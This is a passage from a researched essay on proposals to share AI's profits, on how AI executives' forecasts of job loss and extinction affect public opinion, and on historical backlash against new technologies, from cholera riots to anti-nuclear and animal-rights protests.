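OpenAI included robot taxes and a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in AI's growth in a policy paper in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger fund, which companies would have to join. The table compares these two funds with other plans.

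| Plan | Who would be paid | When | What makes it binding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's wealth fund | Everyone in the United States | Every year | Federal law | Bill introduced June 2026 |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | US citizens | No date set | Nothing yet | Proposal |
| Windfall clause | The public or chosen charities | If profits become enormous | A contract | No leading developer known to have signed |
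| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI's nonprofit | After investors reached their limit | Agreements with investors | Removed in 2025 |
| Developer's fund for displaced workers | People who lose work to AI | After a job loss | A contract, as on the docks | No leading developer appears to have one |
| Founders' pledges | Causes the founders choose | Mostly up to them | Usually only their word | Pledges made |

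Under Sanders's bill, the largest AI companies would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the fund could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year, using about 5 percent of its estimated value, or $350 billion. Someone who loses a $60,000 job would get the same payment as the owner of the company that cut it. If the fund instead divided the $350 billion among 10 million people who had lost work, each would get $35,000. But officials would then have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, and people who received nothing would have less reason to defend the fund.

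A sovereign wealth fund usually invests a government's surplus revenue, as Schena (2026) explains. This one would start with shares in a few companies. If those companies paid small dividends or none, the fund would have to sell stock to pay people. Its value would also fall whenever AI shares did. The $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from before investors had to give up half their holdings.

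OpenAI's version would rely on donated shares. Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates of a 1 to 5 percent stake and said that Congress would probably have to authorize the government to hold the shares. If all the companies in Sanders's plan gave 5 percent instead of half, each person would get about $100 a year by the same calculation. President Trump has also favored the general idea. In June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The fund was still only an idea in October, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a critical blog post.

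The two funds also differ over control. Sanders's bill would give a seven-member commission voting shares, which it could use to block company decisions that hurt the public. That would address the demands of people who want a say in AI as well as those who want money. But a government that owns part of an AI company profits when the company does well and is also supposed to regulate it, a conflict of interest raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Voters who receive a yearly check might also become less willing to support safety rules that would shrink it.

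A windfall clause is a company's promise, made before it is rich, to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford set out the idea in 2020. The threshold might be 1 percent of the world's output, or more than $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever earned. Signing would therefore cost a company almost nothing today, which is the best argument for doing it early. But someone who loses a job next year would get nothing from the clause. A company nearing the threshold would also have a strong incentive to move profits into another firm or spend them on more computers, so the contract would have to anticipate this.

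OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. It removed the cap in a restructuring in October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent. Whether the nonprofit lost by this depends on how much OpenAI eventually produces for its owners. Suppose the investors' limits added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI produced $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but its stake would be worth about $260 billion. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, compared with about $1.3 trillion from its stake.

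The change therefore takes the most from the nonprofit if AI makes a few investors extremely rich, which is the case the cap was designed for. The cap was legally binding, but the parties to it could agree to change it, and the public wasn't one of them.

Founders' gifts depend even more on the giver's choices. In 2024 Sam Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a legally non-binding public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of theirs. These gifts could do enormous good, but a copywriter who loses work to a chatbot has no claim on them, and the founders may reasonably think the money is better spent on malaria or AI safety.

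OpenAI is funding research on these questions. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 projects that will share $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. One is a design for "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes, so workers wouldn't have to prove that they lost a particular job because of AI. Another grant goes to the Windfall Trust for working groups on economic policy in several countries. The results are due in 2027.

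### How people want the gains divided

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69 percent of 1,690 American adults supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund. Support was 64 percent when the question named Sanders as a backer, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, notes that wording can affect such results and that opponents cite property rights and lost investment. It is also easy to agree to a free share of someone else's company, and support might drop after a campaign in which people heard those objections every day.

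Workers seem to want more specific help than a dividend. In a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris, they favored wage insurance, free training at community colleges and notice of layoffs over a check to sit out the transition (Fortune, 2026). Wage insurance pays part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paying job. If it covered half, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year, ten times the first payment from Sanders's fund. In the same poll, 68 percent of business leaders but only 27 percent of workers expected to be better off in five years.

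In *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree*, a survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behavior, 63 percent of the public and 67 percent of professional investors said companies should reinvest profits from AI in their workers. Corporate leaders most often chose research and development (72 percent) and returns to shareholders (54 percent). Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so investors could support workers and still want most of the money to go to shareholders. In Just Capital's 2025 survey, investors favored giving shareholders the majority of the gains.

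Between spring and summer 2026, the share of leaders who planned to use gains from AI to lower prices rose from 29 to 40 percent, according to Just Capital (2026). The share who planned to give laid-off workers severance pay and help finding a job nearly doubled, but only to 21 percent.

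## What developers say about jobs, danger and inevitability

Hardly anyone has yet received money from the plans for sharing AI's gains, so people judge AI companies largely by their products and by what their leaders say. Those leaders have predicted mass unemployment and human extinction, called AI impossible to stop, and promised abundance. Experiments have tested how messages like these affect attitudes, but not whether they lead to violence. A study of 10,000 people would be too small to detect a message that led one listener in ten million to attack someone.

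### Forecasts of mass job loss

In the best-known forecast about jobs, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that within five years AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. In a policy essay in June 2026, he added that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also proposed remedies, including wage insurance, tax breaks for firms that keep their staff and, if demand for human labor falls permanently, a basic income. He was still warning about entry-level jobs in late November, according to Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026).

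Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). But Amodei's forecast covered only entry-level white-collar jobs. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). This doesn't rule out Amodei's forecast, which covers the next five years, but a worker who hears both statements may wonder what the company really believes.

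An early warning about layoffs could reduce resentment if it gives workers and governments time to prepare. But people might also resent hearing it from someone who is selling the product that would cause the layoffs.

Forecasts about AI seem to do little to make people worry about their own jobs. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told some respondents that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because it sounded more believable. None of the dates made much difference to support for retraining or a basic income.

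A pessimistic forecast from a politician can affect what people want from government. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation, and a comparison group read nothing. In the comparison group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it. The table gives the percentage-point change for each statement.

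| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Bad news about jobs made people want more from politicians, but it didn't make them more willing to sign anything. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups.

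About 43 percent of the full sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. The link came at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Still, if thirteen out of fourteen people who say they would sign a petition don't, survey answers are a very poor guide to who would commit a crime.

Job forecasts may also make people less willing to take part in politics. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Those who read that AI would replace workers reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's future than those who read that it would create jobs. Some of this gap may come from the good news raising trust rather than the bad news lowering it. But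 Golin and Rauh also found that workers who learned of a higher risk of automation became less inclined to vote.

In the petition experiment, by contrast, the optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign and the pessimistic one didn't. People who hear that all will be well may feel better about democracy in general but see no need for a petition. It is too early to say whether forecasts of job loss mobilize people or make them give up.

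### Warnings of extinction

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and other company leaders signed a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In September 2026 Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to work together on governing AI and warned that it could outpace humanity's ability to control it, according to Compton and Lachter's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026).

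Warnings about a technology's dangers could reduce grievance if they lead to safeguards that people can see working. But when a developer gives the warning, listeners learn of both a danger and someone to hold responsible for it, and they may reasonably ask why the developer doesn't stop building the technology.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested extinction warnings on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a comparison group saw none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered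 more likely than catastrophe throughout. In one of the three experiments, there were signs that people might take present harms a little less seriously, but a larger follow-up found no such effect. The study therefore gives little support to the fear that talk of runaway AI crowds out questions about jobs and ownership, at least in private opinion.

A whole evening on the subject may have a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Attendees had chosen to come and were already unusually worried, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

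Most voters who expect an AI catastrophe don't treat AI as a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. One-quarter of all voters polled expected extinction but didn't name AI as a top issue, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected it.

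*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize the public, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Based on focus groups with liberals and conservatives, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommended that campaigners start with current problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, and leave future catastrophes until last.

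Extinction warnings are therefore a poor way to start a mass movement, but fear of extinction is the alleged motive in the most serious attack on an AI executive.

### Claims that AI cannot be stopped

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei called AI's progress inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." But in June 2026 he called for a freeze on AI development over concerns about AI improving itself, The News International reported. In December he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

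Developers' views on jobs, danger and inevitability are consistent if companies could stop jointly but each would lose too much by stopping alone. A company that pauses for a year may lose its customers to a rival without keeping the technology from arriving. This argument depends on competition, so a law or treaty that bound all the competitors could make it false, a possibility that the claim "Nobody can stop this" leaves out.

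Telling people that AI is inevitable could calm them or make them desperate. Runciman's theory of relative deprivation implies that people who lose hope become resigned, while Gurr's implies that they get angrier. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports experts' view that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. That is plausible, since someone who believes that no vote or lawsuit can affect AI has less reason to prefer lawful methods. But this is expert judgment, and there seems to be no experiment that separates the effect of calling AI inevitable from the effect of other bad news about it.

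The advice to communicators is nevertheless fairly consistent. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. The institute based this advice on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo similarly suggests telling people that AI's future isn't predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it.

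Telling people "you can shape this" works only if it is true. Residents who have blocked a data center know that they can influence at least part of the AI industry. Voters may be less convinced when a company invites public debate while its leaders pay to defeat regulation. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given millions to a political fund that opposes state AI laws. He is entitled to do so, but his donations make the message sound insincere when it comes from OpenAI.

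### Promises of abundance

Altman wrote in June 2025 that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. By mid-2026 he, Amodei and other leaders were talking less about unemployment and more about productivity and new opportunities. The Chinese report on Amodei's essay, citing Business Insider, attributes the change to preparations to sell shares to the public. Investors do prefer good news, but the leaders may also have changed their minds or noticed how people reacted to their earlier forecasts.

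A promise of abundance relies on Hirschman's tunnel effect, the patience of people who expect their own turn to come. The promise may give a company several calm years, but it also gives people a standard to judge the company by. It won't make people who never believed it more patient.

Many people doubt that AI will be good for workers. The New Republic cites figures showing that 73 percent of AI experts, but only 23 percent of the public, expected AI to have a positive long-term effect on jobs. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026), the largest group of respondents, 37.5 percent, expected companies to profit while workers and consumers lost out. Even the most hopeful group, about a third of the sample, tended to expect higher prices and less hiring. The paper reports more pessimism about prices than Dolan's news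 report on the study suggested. The survey dates from November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

A company might do better by admitting the costs along with the benefits. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues tested this in March 2022 on 8,033 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States (*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, 2024). Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing a labor-saving technology. One group read only about the costs, including a worker's prediction that up to 150 people would lose their jobs. Another read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall. The rest saw four tables with randomly varied figures for jobs, wages and prices.

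On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the fairness of the company's decision at 3.23 when they read only about costs, 3.68 when they read the vague description of costs and benefits, and 3.37 when they saw figures. The figures raised the rating less than a third as much as the vague description did. This may be because the tables showed, on average, prices falling by about 21 percent, but also 100 low-skilled jobs lost for 67 high-skilled jobs gained, and a 25 percent pay cut for the low-skilled workers who remained. People who read only the vague description had probably imagined something better.

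The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether disclosing both sides makes automation seem fairer than saying nothing. The costs-only text quoted a worker who called the change "devastating", and some of the difference may come from that emotional language. None of the descriptions changed support for government policies such as retraining, the most popular policy in every group.

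Price mattered more than anything else in the tables. People rated the decision 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. The GM tomato purée likewise sold well while shoppers could see it was cheaper. A company that wants credit for abundance should probably be able to point to something that already costs less. Vague promises scored better in the experiment, but a real company's customers eventually learn the figures.

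Good news also has less effect than bad news. In an American experiment from May 2024, published in 2025, researchers gave 829 people a mock news article about AI's benefits, 877 people one about its risks, and 1,330 people only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, education and public safety. On seven-point scales, the positive article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, while the negative one lowered it by 0.67. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation and reduced trust in science, but the positive article changed neither. If bad news has nearly three times the effect of good news, an advertising campaign will struggle to offset a year of headlines about layoffs. However, the researchers measured opinions right after people read the articles, and the effects may have faded as quickly as those of the politicians' statements.

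### Who was to blame for the Altman attack?

Two days after the firebomb at Altman's home in April 2026, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan blamed people who warn of catastrophe. "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," he wrote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Others replied that AI executives had issued the same warnings. In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) argued that AI companies had fueled the hostility by telling the public for years that their products could cause mass unemployment or extinction. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

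Krishnan had some grounds for his view, since the accused man allegedly feared extinction and had joined a group that wants to pause AI. But if 27 percent of registered voters expect AI to cause extinction, that is roughly 45 million Americans, and only one of them is accused of this attack, so believing the warning is not enough to make someone violent.

The warnings could still matter. If just one in ten million of those people turned violent, there would be four or five attackers. A message that is harmless to almost everyone who hears it can still influence a rare person's choice of target, particularly if that person is psychotic, as the accused man was, according to his lawyer. "Incite" is the wrong word for this influence, because it implies urging someone to attack. Saying that AI could kill everyone is a claim about risk that experts can debate, but saying that particular executives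 are murderers whom only force can stop gives a listener a target and an excuse to attack.

The case against the companies explains dislike of AI better than it explains this attack. In a Gallup poll that Nolan cites, the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent in a year. Gallup linked the rise to fears about entry-level jobs, which executives had predicted would disappear. But young people also faced a poor job market, which could have made them angry whatever executives said. The accused man could have read about the risk of human extinction from AI in statements by the companies, their critics or both. Anyone who blames the critics for spreading the idea would also have to blame the executives who signed the 2023 statement.

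If an executive sincerely believes that his product could kill everyone, building it is more objectionable than admitting the danger. The New Republic therefore examines companies' actions as closely as their statements. It notes that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield it from liability for large-scale harm caused by its models, while Anthropic opposed the bill. When a company warns of disaster but also seeks protection from the resulting lawsuits, its warning looks like marketing.

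People who work on AI safety said they could warn about AI and still condemn violence. They can do both, just as a doctor can say that cigarettes kill without approving of attacks on tobacco executives. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI's dangers, called the attack horrifying and said it was inappropriate to blame the safety community. But he acknowledged that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and he wanted preventing radicalization to be "an active, ongoing effort".

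Silence would also put people at risk. Suppose that frank warnings lead to one extra death a year from attacks, but also persuade governments to adopt safeguards that cut the yearly chance of an accident killing 100,000 people by one in 10,000. The safeguards would save ten lives a year on average, far more than the one lost to attacks. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a warning that leads to no safeguards has no such benefit. But anyone who wants experts to keep quiet for safety's sake has to count the people their warnings might protect.

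Hiding a danger also tends to fail. British ministers' assurances that beef was safe did lasting damage to public trust once people began dying. AI companies have thousands of employees who could reveal what their leaders privately believe. Exaggeration damages trust too, as it did for OpenAI when the harm it had feared from GPT-2 didn't appear. A company can limit both problems by publishing the evidence for a warning, saying how uncertain that evidence is and correcting the warning when the facts change.

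### Attacks that began with a rumor

Even careful communication can't prevent every attack, because people sometimes retaliate against those who haven't harmed them. When cholera spread across Europe in the early 1830s, crowds from Russia to Britain attacked doctors, hospitals and officials. Many rioters believed that the authorities or doctors were deliberately killing the poor.

Liverpool had eight riots in about two weeks in May and June 1832. The crowds thought that doctors were taking cholera patients to the hospital to kill them and dissect their bodies. The rumor was false, but people found it easy to believe because they knew that doctors had already profited from crime against the poor. Anatomists needed corpses, and thieves dug them up from graveyards. In 1828 William Burke and William Hare murdered 16 people in Edinburgh and sold the bodies to an anatomy lecturer.

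The Liverpool riots stopped soon after Catholic priests read an appeal for calm from their pulpits and a respected local doctor published another. Many of the rioters were poor Irish Catholics, who had more reason to trust a priest than a surgeon. The timing suggests that the appeals helped, particularly since the epidemic continued, but the crowds may also have tired. Scientific knowledge alone did not end cholera riots elsewhere. The historian Samuel Cohn has traced them into the twentieth century, decades after Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes the disease.

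In 2020, people in Britain set fire to phone masts and abused telephone engineers in the street in response to a rumor that 5G radio signals caused COVID-19 or weakened people's resistance to it. In some versions of the rumor, governments or billionaires such as Bill Gates had planned this. One of the damaged masts served an emergency hospital in Birmingham, and the damage made it harder for patients to call their families.

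The psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain that year and found that those who believed the 5G rumor were angrier and more inclined to see violence as justified. The survey can't show that the belief caused the anger, since angry people may be quicker to believe such rumors. But it suggests that people can feel the same way about an imagined injustice as they do about a real one.

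The fires peaked in April 2020 and then became less common. By then YouTube had started removing videos that linked 5G to the virus, WhatsApp had made it harder to forward viral messages, and police had begun arresting suspects. A court later jailed one arsonist for three years. The removals, forwarding limits and arrests all came within a few weeks, while the rumor was also losing its novelty, so it is impossible to say which measure reduced the fires most. People who already believe in a cover-up can also take the removal of videos as proof of it.

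Phone companies denied the rumor from the start, but as with the Liverpool surgeons, believers expected the accused to deny it. An AI company facing a false rumor would have the same problem. Its denial would probably be less convincing than one from a union, a local doctor or a scientist who has criticized the company before.

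## How governments and companies respond to opposition

When explanations don't win opponents over, a government or company can meet some of their demands, punish those who break the law, or protect the people whom opponents threaten. Many do all three at once. After the Swing riots, for example, the British government hanged rioters while it was preparing to give more people the vote.

### Did the Swing riots win the Reform Act?

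In March 1831 the House of Commons voted 302 to 301 for a bill to reform Parliament. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a larger majority, so he got the king to call an election, which became in effect a referendum on the bill. Grey's Whigs and their Radical allies supported reform, and most Tories opposed it. The reformers' average share of seats in English constituencies rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

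Most of the Swing riots took place between these two elections. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, used this timing to test whether the riots had helped the reformers. They counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots were within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies, then compared constituencies with similar voting rules, economies and past support for the Whigs and for reform. Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no clear difference, which suggests that voters reacted to what they had seen for themselves. The riots also didn't predict the result of the 1830 election, as they would have if rioting areas had always leaned toward the Whigs.

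Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the reformers' gain. That seems high, because they estimate that the riots raised the reformers' average share from 42.9 to 48.1 percent, which is 38 percent of the total rise. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large. One predicted how many riots each constituency would have from its walking distance to Sevenoaks in Kent, where the first riots broke out. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that these larger estimates result from the method, which ignored differences in how constituencies responded to riots. Saiegh also rejects the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill and that fear of revolution drove the Whig vote.

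The riots may well have won the reformers some seats, but the reform bill still had to pass the House of Lords, which rejected it that autumn and gave way only in 1832, after unrest in the industrial towns. The act gave seats to the growing industrial cities and raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, mainly by adding people with property. The farm laborers who had rioted for work and wages didn't gain from it, and they still couldn't vote.

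Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. Scattered attacks on executives are not a credible threat of revolution.

Concessions don't necessarily reduce complaints. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that places newly represented in Parliament after the 1832 Reform Act petitioned it more. Officials who judge a concession by whether complaints stop might consider this a failure, but petitions are a much better outcome than arson.

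### Nuclear power and the death at Creys-Malville

In February 1975, German and French activists occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in southwestern Germany. Police evicted them two days later. Soon afterwards, 28,000 people rallied, and activists retook the site and held it for almost nine months. The authorities repeatedly suspended construction and eventually abandoned the project, according to the historian Tompkins.

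Activists elsewhere tried to copy the occupation at Wyhl, but the police had learned from it too. Milder explains in *The New Watch on the Rhine* that the occupation followed years of building alliances, so visitors couldn't simply repeat the method at home. Attempts to occupy sites at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, turned into pitched battles.

The worst clash took place in France on July 31, 1977, when demonstrators marched toward the Superphénix reactor, then under construction at Creys-Malville, near Lyon. Time's *Environmentalists lost a battle but still expect to win the war* put their number at perhaps 30,000 and listed concussion grenades and Molotov cocktails among the weapons used. The organizers had called for "non-violent but offensive" action, which gave little guidance to a crowd that included pacifists and people ready to fight.

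The consortium building the reactor helped the police prepare for the march. It sent a representative to study the German protests, advised the local prefect on how to keep people away, and supplied a film of the protests that police showed to every unit commander. Police stopped the march a kilometer from the site. A stun grenade killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old physics teacher. Two other demonstrators and a police officer lost limbs.

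Tompkins writes that the organizers never called another mass demonstration, though protest continued for two decades, eventually led by professional environmental groups. In January 1982, a Swiss activist fired rockets at the unfinished Superphénix reactor, damaging the building but hurting nobody. In 1997, after the Greens joined the governing coalition, the French government decided to close the reactor.

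In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak compared how far governments carried out their nuclear plans with how many people protested.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Share reached by 1988 | Protest participants per million people, 1975–1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | 9,000 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | 24,000 |
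| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 26,000 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 15,000 |

Protest against nuclear power was greatest where opponents had some success but not too much. In France they had almost none, and many gave up after the Socialists won power in 1981 and broke their promises to change course. A slight majority of the French opposed nuclear power in 1978, but by 1987 France was the only one of eight countries surveyed with a majority in favor. Koopmans and Duyvendak think people stopped seeing nuclear power as a problem once they felt they could do nothing about it. This resembles the "informed fatalism" that British researchers found about unfair rewards, and it suggests that people who can't influence a decision more often resign themselves to it than turn violent.

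The Dutch government mostly gave way to opponents of nuclear power. It delayed its plans for three large nuclear plants until it had safety studies, then until after an election, and then until after a national debate, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, it quickly postponed a decision on two new plants, and only a few dozen people came to each of the rallies that followed. In West Germany, where the federal government stayed firmly in favor of nuclear power, there were mass demonstrations and sabotage of power pylons.

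These comparisons cover few countries, which differed in many other ways. Rucht's *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* compared the United States, France and West Germany and argued that theories based on the openness of a political system were too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics. The German anti-nuclear movement also gave rise to the Green Party, as DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action* recounts, so people who had fought police at a building site could later vote for a party that shared their aim.

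### Laws against attacks on animal research

Britain and the United States responded to animal-rights extremists with laws to protect the laboratories and the firms that dealt with them.

In 2005 Britain made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to threaten people because of their links to an animal research organization. The law also made it a crime to use some civil wrongs, such as trespass, to make a supplier drop a laboratory. Police arrested the leaders of the main campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences in 2007, and in 2009 courts sentenced seven people to between four and 11 years for conspiracy to blackmail. That was already a crime before the 2005 law, so, as with the Frame-Breaking Act, older laws could deal with the worst offenders.

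Drug companies counted far fewer attacks and threatening visits to homes in Britain from the middle of the decade. The new law, the arrests and court orders against protesters all came within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate. Some of the violence also seems to have moved abroad, though the attackers there may never have been active in Britain. In 2009 militants burned down the Austrian hunting lodge of Daniel Vasella, who ran the Swiss drug company Novartis, and stole his mother's ashes from a Swiss grave.

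American law gave less immediate protection. Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, widening a 1992 law to cover threats against researchers' families and firms connected with laboratories. Attackers still flooded the home of a scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2007, firebombed a scientist's home in Santa Cruz in 2008 and burned another Los Angeles researcher's car in 2009. There might have been more attacks without the law.

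Measures against violent activists also affected peaceful campaigners. After the University of Oxford won a court order in 2004, protesters could hold regular demonstrations opposite its new animal laboratory for only a few hours a week, even if they had never threatened anyone. In California, prosecutors used the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 against four activists over demonstrations at researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the charges in 2010 because the indictment didn't say clearly enough what crime each person had committed. Five other activists sued, saying the act made them afraid to protest, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that they had no reasonable fear of prosecution. The act exempts speech that the Constitution protects, but the risk of facing a terrorism charge may still deter people from protesting lawfully.

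British scientists also began to defend their work in public. Hundreds of people marched in support of the Oxford laboratory in 2006, and since 2014 many institutions have signed an agreement to be more open about animal research. Openness wouldn't satisfy people who want all such research to end, but it helps everyone else judge the research.

### The radical flank effect

Companies that refuse to negotiate after an attack often say that concessions would reward violence. Whether violence helps a cause depends partly on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in research on the American civil rights movement. In 1984 he reported that outside donations to moderate Black organizations had risen as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. Donors may have preferred to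 deal with the moderates, but they may also have become more aware of racial injustice for other reasons.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. In six experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when they read that it used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. The result held for several causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. In an earlier experiment, Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson found that violence by anti-racist protesters even increased support for the white nationalists they attacked.

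In two experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, the same three researchers described moderate and radical groups within the animal-rights and climate movements. People supported the moderate group more when a radical group in the same movement used tactics such as property destruction or violence. Although the moderates' own behavior was the same, they seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

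These findings are consistent if the effect of an attack depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. An attack makes the attackers less popular, and it damages the whole movement if the public sees it as one body, but it can help a moderate group that is clearly separate. Groups that want to pause AI development therefore have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to condemn attacks quickly. Support for a group is still different from support for its policy, since someone may come to prefer a peaceful pause campaign to a violent one and still oppose a pause.

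Evidence from real riots is mixed on whether violence reduces support for a cause. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support for Spain's 15-M protest movement fell by about 12 percentage points after riots in Barcelona in 2016. Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white American voters toward the Republicans. But Ryan Enos and colleagues found that local voters became more willing to pay for public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Perhaps people who saw the riot as a response to an injustice wanted to correct that injustice.

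None of this research concerns AI, and experiments on people's views of a fictional group can't show how a government would react. Britain's lasting response to attacks on scientists included new limits on protest that also applied to moderates.

### Guarding people and watching critics

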